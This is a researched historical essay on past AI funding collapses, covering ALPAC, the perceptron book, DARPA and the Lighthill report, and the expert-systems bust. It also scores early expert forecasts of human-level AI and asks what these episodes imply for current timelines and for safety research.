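# What past AI funding collapses reveal about current timelines and the durability of safety agendas

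## What counts as an AI funding collapse

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to make machines do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as translating a text or diagnosing an illness. It became a field with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the workshop $7,500, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US National Research Council's history of government support for computing. Federal money followed, and from the 1960s to the 1990s the defence research agency DARPA (ARPA in some years) provided most of the American funding. A field with so few funders can lose its funding quickly, and parts of AI have done so more than once.

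An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and public interest in it fall sharply. The term dates from about 1984, when a conference panel discussed an AI winter as a worst case (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). A funding collapse is narrower in scope and means a large fall in AI funding from its main sources that lasts at least two years. A fall in share prices alone does not count, because a company whose shares have halved can still pay its researchers.

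### Money, attention, people and progress

Histories of AI tend to treat declines in funding, public attention, the number of researchers, and technical progress as a single "winter". *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on AI and games, tells the familiar story in which research funding "all but dried up". In that account, researchers still made progress, so funding and technical progress did not decline together.

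The number of AI researchers does not seem to have fallen when the famous laboratories lost funding in the 1970s. Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) reports that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the ACM, the main professional society for computing, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership is a loose measure, since people could join without being paid to work on AI, but a near-tripling is hard to reconcile with researchers leaving the field in large numbers.

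Haigh also charted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs in a large body of English text. Its growth stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was generous, then continued through the 1970s, when ARPA had become strict. DARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford after 1969 "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the National Research Council, but the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Historians dispute whether the 1970s were a winter. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, ARPA did cut AI funding in those years, because the pioneers had made promises they could not keep.

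The collapse of the late 1980s is much less controversial, but the four measures give different dates for it too. It is usually said to have begun in 1987, yet federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Without Strategic Computing, DARPA's largest programme, the total fell only slightly, from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988. The market for specialised AI computers failed before federal spending fell.

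Haigh found in a later Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, that by 2010 writers mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Over part of the same period, annual American AI-related patents rose from roughly 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Looser rules on patenting algorithms explain some of that rise, but companies were also building AI techniques into larger products where customers wouldn't notice them.

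This drift has ordinary causes. A funding agency can change its priorities within one budget year, but a doctoral student who started under the old budget finishes under the new one. Delays can be much longer. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-technology researchers talk to journalists, reports the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that American government cuts in the 1970s helped cause the AI winter of the 1980s. Attention depends on products and the press, while progress depends partly on computers getting cheaper, which happens whether or not AI is in favour.

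Changing labels also make a funding collapse harder to identify. From the 1980s onward, researchers revived neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units) under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", because "AI" then meant something else. A fall in AI funding can therefore partly reflect research being funded under another name.

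*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) converts 16 published charts of AI's history to a scale from +10 for high summer to −10 for deep winter. The years of active research on the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by programs, came out mostly as winter, and none of the charts mentioned the project as a boom. Whether a period counts as a collapse also depends on the country. Haigh notes that AI funding and AI papers in South Korea both rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

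### Four episodes

Most arguments from history rest on four episodes, two of which each concern a single branch of AI. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) describes how a government committee's report of November 1966 ended substantial American funding for machine translation. For neural networks, the decisive text was a book about perceptrons, an early type of network. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that the book's arguments applied only to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections, although readers widely took them to apply to the whole approach.

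The other two episodes are broader. One is the tightening of funding at DARPA and in Britain between 1969 and 1975. The other is the end of the boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects what standard histories and textbooks report about several of these cuts.

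| Episode | Payer | Trigger | What the payers cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | US Department of Defense, National Science Foundation, CIA | The committee, known as ALPAC, found no useful machine translation and no early prospect of any | Substantial US funding, for some twenty years by the account of Hutchins; a few projects ran on to 1972 and 1975 |
| Neural networks, after 1969 | US Navy, for the perceptron | *Perceptrons* (1969), by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert | Nearly all money for neural-network research, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes |
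| DARPA and Britain, 1969 to 1975 | DARPA; Britain's Science Research Council | A US law, the Mansfield Amendment, that tied defence research to military uses; James Lighthill's sceptical report of 1973 | DARPA moved money out of robotics and open-ended research; Britain ended support in all but two universities |
| Expert systems, from 1987 | DARPA, large companies, venture investors | Cheap workstations undercut specialised AI computers; contractors missed DARPA's milestones; expert systems proved costly to maintain | DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle and turned to high-performance computing; companies gave up expert-system software |

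Only the expert-systems episode clearly fits the definition of a funding collapse. Machine translation and neural networks lost severe amounts of funding, but AI as a whole kept its main funders. Much of the change in the DARPA half of the third row was a shift of funding from one kind of AI research to another.

The funders overlap heavily, and American defence money appears in every row. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended on so few sponsors: a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work, the work needed large and expensive computers, and for decades it produced nothing with clear commercial potential. By the 1980s the commercial potential was clearer, which is why companies and investors appear only in the bottom row.

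### What people infer from the history

The most common inference is that a boom will end in a bust. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) expresses this mathematically, using a model of how innovations spread through networks. In the model, investors race to meet growing demand, overshoot it, and pull back. Demand then recovers, and the next boom and bust are generally larger than the last. The paper concludes that AI risks another round of "overshoot and collapse".

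A model like this shows that such cycles can arise. Whether AI is in one now depends on who is paying and what they expect in return. The evidence to look for is therefore the extent of commercial self-funding, which means paying for AI development from sales or a company's other profits rather than from grants, new investment or debt. By 1989, for example, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its in-house expert systems, and it claimed that two of those systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Unlike a start-up living on venture capital, it had a reason to keep paying that did not depend on anyone's hopes for AI.

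A forecaster's starting probability also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster counts. A list made up only of AI winters contains nothing but busts. In the second Communications of the ACM column, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, the software that now holds most corporate records. Both began as ambitious ideas of disputed practicality, led to impressive prototypes in industrial and academic laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups with university ties. The database companies, including Oracle, thrived, so any estimate of how often booms of this kind fail has to count them too.

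People also infer that AI experts' timelines are too optimistic. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when some level of AI arrives. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance by 2035, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100 has a timeline with a median of 2050. The level is usually high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A program that beats every chess player is not HLMI, but a system that could do every job in a hospital, from surgery to boiler repair, for less than the present wage bill would be well on the way.

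Muehlhauser started from the claim that AI has a record of hype and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic. After reading the original predictions in context, he concluded more narrowly that the optimism about HLMI came mainly between 1956 and 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was about narrow expert systems that companies could sell, and the collection of forecasts he examined includes only three individual HLMI predictions published between 1971 and 1992. If that is right, the crash of the late 1980s is evidence against the sales forecasts of the day but has little bearing on expert timelines.

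A proper test would need dated forecasts from a broad group of experts, with probabilities, about the same level of AI. Probabilities matter because a forecaster who gave even odds of HLMI by 2000 was not far wrong just because it didn't arrive by then. Almost no early forecasts meet these conditions. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists covered intelligence at "adult human level", a looser target than HLMI, and apparently included no question about how confident they were. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey before 2005. About 70 per cent of the 65 individual forecasts in his collection come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012.

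A third inference is that safety work ends when AI funding collapses. AI safety was not a named field during any of the four episodes, so the historical evidence has to come from safety-adjacent research, meaning earlier work on explaining, verifying or limiting AI systems. One example is TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, a Stanford expert system that helped physicians diagnose blood infections. TEIRESIAS showed users the basis of MYCIN's reasoning and made MYCIN's rules easier to change.

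The worry has some logic, because an agency that funds both a system and the work of explaining it can cut both with one decision. A letter printed with the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (1966) mentions a similar fear, that readers would take the case against machine translation as a reason to also stop supporting the related science of computational linguistics.

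Neural network research turned out differently. Olazaran found that a small number of researchers, relatively more of them in Europe, continued through the 1970s, often by moving towards neuroscience and psychology. They did important work but were too isolated to seriously challenge the dominant approach. Whether an idea survived is therefore a separate question from whether a research programme survived, with people, students and a budget. Answering both questions for safety would require following particular projects across a collapse and recording who paid for them before and after, where the staff went, and whether anyone later used the methods.

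### A sample of one to four

The number of past AI funding collapses depends on the definition. A strict definition includes only the collapse of the late 1980s. Including the 1970s makes two, and adding the losses in machine translation and neural networks makes four.

The number of collapses counted makes a large difference to any forecast. Counting one in the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop implies a hazard rate (the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet) of about 1.4 per cent, while counting four implies 5.7 per cent. The chance of a collapse over ten years is 13 per cent at the lower rate and 44 per cent at the higher one. The rate is uncertain even if only one collapse is counted. If collapses come at random and at a constant rate, one event in seventy years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 8 per cent a year.

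Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the episodes as independent. They involved the same country and the same funder, and if Hendler is right, one of them helped cause another. The number of histories that mention a winter does not enlarge the sample either. Haigh suspects that the story of a 1970s winter owes more to online summaries than to scholarly research. If so, sixteen charts that agree may all be repeating one opinion.

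## What experts predicted between 1956 and 1973

The belief that AI's founders were wildly optimistic rests on very few statements. Of the 65 forecasts Muehlhauser sorted, only five were made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Later writers repeat the boldest ones, often without the conditions and definitions needed to judge whether a forecast failed.

### Simon and Newell

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his partner on some of the first AI programs. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), credits the content to both men.

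Simon told the diners that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. He gave no date for that, but he made four narrower forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements" about them. Psychologists heavily criticized this last claim, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in a chapter on Simon.

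The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik six weeks before the talk, and the society had close ties to the American military. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that the talk helped bring AI to ARPA's attention and then brought it ARPA funding. Colleagues objected at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman called the statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* offered forecasters a rule: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to alert society to developments "only a decade off", so they evidently took their ten-year timeline seriously.

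In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the sentence comes from a passage about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. Simon expected people to keep some face-to-face service jobs and jobs that require flexible movement in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had HLMI in mind.

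Comparative advantage does not soften Simon's claim about what machines would be technically able to do. It determines who does a job, and a person can keep a job that a machine would do better if the machine is worth more elsewhere. Thomas Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Simon put the claim more strongly the same year, predicting that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years" and that the brain's problem-solving powers would have a mechanical equivalent "within the next decade". Simon expected that more people would then work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives.

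### Good, Minsky and Licklider

The British mathematician I. J. Good made a series of forecasts that show him changing his mind. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989, centred on 1979. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He predicted that once a machine costing perhaps $100 million was good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work.

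In 1962 Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, engineers could build one with the intelligence of a baby for more money, and a "baby Newton" for slightly more. He put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million give or take a factor of ten.

By 1965 Good was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and about the danger that it would make humanity redundant. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he gave the date as "c. 1994 ± 10". His central estimate had moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, so the expected wait had grown slightly, from 20 years to 24. The comparison is rough because the earlier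 estimate was for a useful artificial brain, which is a lower bar than an ultraintelligent machine.

Marvin Minsky, who built up the AI laboratory at MIT, became bolder over the same decade. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

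J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was much more cautious. His 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* proposed a close partnership in which people set the goals and computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He wrote that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

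Licklider later became the first director of ARPA's computing office, where he approved much of the early spending and funded MIT generously. He had already said in print that machines might need human partners for centuries, but he could support AI research for what it would do for computing in the meantime. This complicates Garvey's account of how promises led to funding, though Simon's forecasts may well have drawn the agency's interest.

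### Two second-hand reports

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself.

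Minsky denied having said it. According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, he did so vehemently and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Darrach was not a careful reporter. He misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

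Minsky's account of what he did believe is also hard to check. He recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy's remark before 1977, or of Minsky's agreement with it before 1981. The quotation does fit badly with Minsky's signed 1967 statement, which allowed a whole generation. A forecaster scoring the period should leave the quotation out.

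The other second-hand forecasts come from letters to James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who spent two months in 1972 assessing AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) records that "able and respected scientists" wrote that the 1980s might bring "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base". They also saw "awe-inspiring possibilities" in machines that exceeded human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill named none of the writers. They are unlikely to have included leading Americans such as McCarthy and Minsky, because Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had read their work without asking for their opinions.

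A few pages later, however, Lighthill wrote that most people who had studied general problem-solving programs thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn and use a large store of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century. He also noted that the published predictions went beyond what most AI researchers expected, and that those researchers were embarrassed when the predictions failed. Lighthill was hostile to much of AI, so he had little reason to make its researchers look more cautious than they were.

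### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Latest date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer finds and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | Unclear, since the forecast named no critics |
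| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | 1989 | Missed, if the machine had to be able to design its successor |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Licklider, 1960: how long the partnership stays useful | 1975 to 2465 | Almost impossible to miss |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people "within our lifetime" | 2016, when he died | Did not happen, but he had said "may" |
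| Good, 1962: an intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | About 1997, counting 30 years | Missed |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 2004 | Missed |

The chess forecast is the easiest to score because the event was clearly defined and eventually happened. Simon allowed ten years for it, but it took forty. In 1972, five years after his deadline, the best programs played at the level of experienced county club players in England, and Lighthill noted that chess masters beat them easily. IBM's Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997.

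The error was partly about timing and partly about what mastering chess would show. Some early researchers believed that a machine that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intellect, so a chess forecast seemed relevant to intelligence in general. Lighthill already doubted this. He attributed the chess programs' strength mainly to the human knowledge in their evaluation functions, the formulas that rate a position, and credited the computer with speed and reliability. Deep Blue could do nothing of note besides play chess. If it had arrived in 1967, Simon's forecast would have been correct, but HLMI would still have been far away.

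Most of the other predictions failed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how far off experts usually are. They come from only four forecasters, counting Simon and Newell as one, and Good alone supplies four of the eleven rows. Only Good gave odds or a range narrow enough to be informative.

### The survey of 1972

The best evidence about ordinary expert opinion is a 1972 survey in which 67 computer scientists estimated how many years away a system with adult-human-level intelligence was. Michie reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, notes in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that it is unclear whether he ran the survey himself.

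Michie printed the answers only as a graph. The figures come from a table in another paper of that year, by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, who themselves described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought. By that table, 27 per cent of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

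The median falls in the middle group. By year 20 the running total is 27 per cent, so it needs another 23 points to reach 50. If the 32 per cent in the middle group spread their answers evenly over their 30 years, then

median = 20 + 30 × (23 / 32) ≈ 42 years,

which points to 2014. The even spread is an assumption. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, thinks that respondents had only five options to choose from, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. She takes the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. She also counts 63 respondents where Michie has 67, possibly because a few people skipped the question.

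Both dates passed without a system that clearly met the description, so the typical respondent was also too optimistic. But predicting 42 or 50 years for something that takes 55 or 60 is a much smaller proportional error than predicting 10 years for something that takes 40. The 1972 median forecast was also longer than those in almost all the later surveys Grace compared it with. In the 2023 survey listed by AI Impacts, the median date was only 24 years away.

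Michie put little weight on the numbers. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development, and that one could only collect subjective opinions. The poll also covered the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of respondents called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

Caution can serve a researcher's interests as well as optimism can. In June 1972 Michie brought ten men, most of them AI researchers, to Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023) studied the meeting's archives and argues in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* that the men's claim that it was "too early" to speculate about such effects was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. There is no evidence that similar worries affected the poll. But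 a researcher who predicts that human-level machines are fifty years away has less to answer for now, so forecasters should not assume that all the pressures on experts favour early dates.

### The sceptics

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published one of the first book-length attacks on AI in 1961. He argued that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser found no answer in the book to the obvious reply that if human brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, machines might be too. Taube also seemed to deny that machines could learn, while admitting that some programs learned to play games. One of these, Arthur Samuel's draughts program, eventually played far better than Samuel did.

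Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, which computers lack. Machine translation did disappoint, but Taube gave little reason to think a computer could never have something like intuition, and Muehlhauser stopped reading his book after four chapters.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, was more cautious at a panel discussion in 1961. He said that a computer could imitate any process that someone could describe exactly, but that nobody could describe the brain in that detail. He thought computers were good at long calculations and bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. Those tasks might need a different type of machine, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple function. Two years later he wrote that if machines ever became smarter than people, it would be "a long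 way in the future".

Muehlhauser regards Shannon's expectations as reasonable in hindsight, though they are hard to score because Shannon gave no dates. Shannon described a different machine, similar to the neural networks that dominate AI today, but in 1963 he expected no spectacular results from that research for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was much more hopeful about heuristic programming, Simon and Newell's method, which uses rules of thumb to avoid searching every possibility.

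The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the criticisms that hold up best. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that AI programs had early successes on simple problems and then stalled. He thought people handle harder problems by using a sense of context and relevance that step-by-step rules did not capture. Some histories treat Dreyfus as ill-informed. Muehlhauser expected to agree, but after reading the report he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Few AI researchers responded to Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented him.

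Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. He was right about those methods, and a funder who took him seriously in 1965 would have expected slow progress from them. But a funder who took his wording literally would also have written off every later approach.

Resisting the optimists took no special expertise. At the 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired the ALPAC committee, began by admitting he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" and left unconvinced.

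Muehlhauser guesses that he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the field for more than 40 hours at the time, but could have accepted the optimists' predictions after fewer than 15. He made that guess knowing how the next fifty years went, and he says he cannot be sure how persuasive Dreyfus would have seemed in 1965.

### Why the early experts look so alike

Most early AI papers contain no forecast of general machine intelligence, so a collection of forecasts includes only the researchers who chose to make one. Those who expected little for fifty years had less reason to write that down. Grace similarly notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than private views. Besides the 1972 poll, which had 63 respondents, the dataset she used has only eleven predictions from before 1980, yet those few have shaped the field's reputation far more than the poll has.

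Later writers narrow the sample further by repeating some predictions more than others. They still repeat the *Life* quotation despite Minsky's denial, but their lists of early predictions seldom include Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years, which appeared in a widely read paper. A similar selection makes the sceptics of the 1960s look wiser as a group than they were, because people remember Dreyfus and forget Taube.

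People at the time knew they disagreed. Shannon described a chart by his friend Ed Moore, who had arranged computer scientists along a line. They ranged from those who saw computers as "glorified slide rules" to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. Moore put Shannon "a little left of center", slightly towards the believers, and Shannon placed Pierce near the middle.

Timing, as well as selective quotation, may explain the gap between the famous individuals' predictions and the poll. Most of the bold statements date from 1957 to 1967, and the 1972 respondents had seen several of those deadlines pass. Optimism may have been common early on and then faded. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and McCarthy himself recalled in 2006 that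 AI had proved "harder than we thought". No one polled the field in 1960, so it is unknown how many of its members shared Simon's timetable.

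## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1975

These cuts came partly because AI's founders had promised too much, which is the usual explanation, but each funder also had a narrower reason. The American agencies funding machine translation wanted to know whether it was cheaper than hiring human translators. Congress wanted the military to fund less university science. Britain's Science Research Council was worried about a growing number of grant applications and one expensive laboratory.

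### Machine translation

By 1963 three American agencies had been funding machine translation for about a decade. They asked for advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which set up ALPAC under John Pierce. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two possible reasons to fund such work. It could be challenging research that was broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or better performance. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for the practical benefits, so it judged the research as a service, comparing machine translation with human translators of Russian on price and quality.

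Translators were plentiful. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Federal agencies spent roughly $13 million a year on translation of all kinds. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise a badly paid trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

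To compare quality, ALPAC used a 1965 reading test of the Air Force's translation system. Readers received Russian documents in a human translation, an unedited machine translation, or a machine translation corrected by an editor. The table shows how readers of the machine versions did compared with readers of the human translation.

| Version | Subject | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
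|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | Physics | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Raw output | Earth sciences | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Edited output | Physics | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Edited output | Earth sciences | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing machine translations restored most of their accuracy but eliminated the savings in time and money. When Georgetown University's project edited its output in 1962, after eight years of work, the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The Air Force's system took 109 days to translate an average document. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, so they were faster for anything shorter than about 34,000 words. Most of the machine system's delay came from editing, production and queues, which a faster computer would not have shortened.

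ALPAC's cost estimate, which Hutchins summarises, included readers' time. If people took twice as long to read raw machine output, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. By the same calculation, raw output was cheaper for a document with only a few readers, provided they could tolerate the errors.

Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but finds fault with parts of the comparison. ALPAC compared the output of four general systems, two of them still prototypes, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration program built to handle only a restricted set of sentences, and remarked that the older translations were easier to read. It considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, and ignored business and other languages. Its figure of $20 million spent over ten years also included conferences, work abroad and probably a lot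 of computer equipment. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million to $13 million.

The committee did want research on language and computers to continue. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres, more than the $2 million a year that the agencies had averaged on machine translation by ALPAC's count. But he made this proposal in a covering letter, and the report's recommendations were mostly about evaluating translations and helping human translators work faster.

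The cut was also less sudden than is often assumed. Hutchins notes that projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown received no funding after 1963. These decisions came before the ALPAC report, which confirmed a retreat already under way. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions with projects left, including the University of Texas and the CIA.

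### Perceptrons

Neural network research lost its funding without a decision by any committee. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold. It learns by changing the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert asked which patterns such a device could recognise with the best possible weights.

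A small example shows the kind of limit they found. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights a and b and a threshold t. It should fire only when exactly one input is 1.

- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0, and the perceptron must not fire, so t is at least 0.
- With only the first input at 1 it must fire, so a is greater than t.
- With only the second input at 1 it must fire, so b is greater than t.

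Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron also fires when both inputs are 1. No weights can prevent this, so training will not help.

Rosenblatt's perceptrons were more capable than this because they had a fixed layer of detectors between the image and the adjustable weights. The book's main theorems covered these machines too. A perceptron can determine whether an image contains an odd number of dots only if it has a detector connected to every point in the image. If each detector can be connected to only a limited number of points, no perceptron can determine, for images of every size, whether a figure is in one piece.

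These proofs, as Olazaran showed, apply only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Networks with several layers can easily solve the two-input problem. One unit fires when at least one input is on, a second fires when both are on, and a third subtracts the second from the first. In 1969, researchers lacked a good way to train the inner layers. Minsky and Papert judged, without proof, that adding layers would be sterile, and the revival of neural networks in the 1980s was evidence against that judgement.

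It is harder to establish how much money the book cost the field. The book gave sponsors a respectable reason to refuse funding, but they already had a rival approach to support. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who founded the three leading American laboratories, all preferred programs that manipulated symbols by rules. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's best-known advocate, died in 1971. The book probably hastened a decline that also had other causes.

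### The Mansfield Amendment

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function or operation. The National Research Council dates it to 19 November 1969, as part of Public Law 91-121, the defence authorisation act for the 1970 budget year. Haigh puts the law in 1973, but 1969 is the right date for the Mansfield Amendment.

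Congress relaxed the rule within a year, so the strict wording applied to only one year's budget. The next authorisation act, Public Law 91-441 of October 1970, required only that research have a potential relationship to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. A Secretary who wanted to fund AI could easily have found a potential military use for it.

The amendment continued to have influence after its wording lapsed. According to the National Research Council, the Department of Defense transferred several basic research programmes in computer science to the National Science Foundation. Managers of DARPA's computing office now had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military. Some members of Congress asked why the agency was paying for programs that played chess and draughts.

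A change inside the agency had a similar effect. Before 1969, much of the money for AI came through larger projects. MIT's Project MAC, which developed computers that many people could use at once, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI and set few specific objectives for it. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of the computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. Officials and politicians could then see what AI cost and ask what they were getting for it.

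### The speech programme

Roberts was willing to fund AI research that had a target. In 1971 he started Speech Understanding Research, a programme to build a system that could understand continuous speech. He did so against the advice of another committee under Pierce. Pierce had attacked speech recognition in print in 1969 and, by Roberts's account, thought it impossible for a computer to understand speech.

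Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five. The largest contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

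At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed at the start exactly how they would test the systems, and they quarrelled over the testing. Some of DARPA's own managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency ended it instead of funding the second five years. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

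ALPAC had found machine translation worse than human translation, whereas HARPY arguably did what its sponsor had asked. Having a numerical target did not protect the programme, because nobody had settled what would count as meeting it.

Some of the work survived outside DARPA. James and Janet Baker, two students at Carnegie Mellon, had developed a statistical approach based on how often words follow one another. They took it to IBM in 1975 and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems, which later sold one of the leading speech-recognition products. The Office of Naval Research published reports in 1979 and 1980 on what the programme had achieved and where it had failed. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, had pressed for this review because he thought later researchers would need it.

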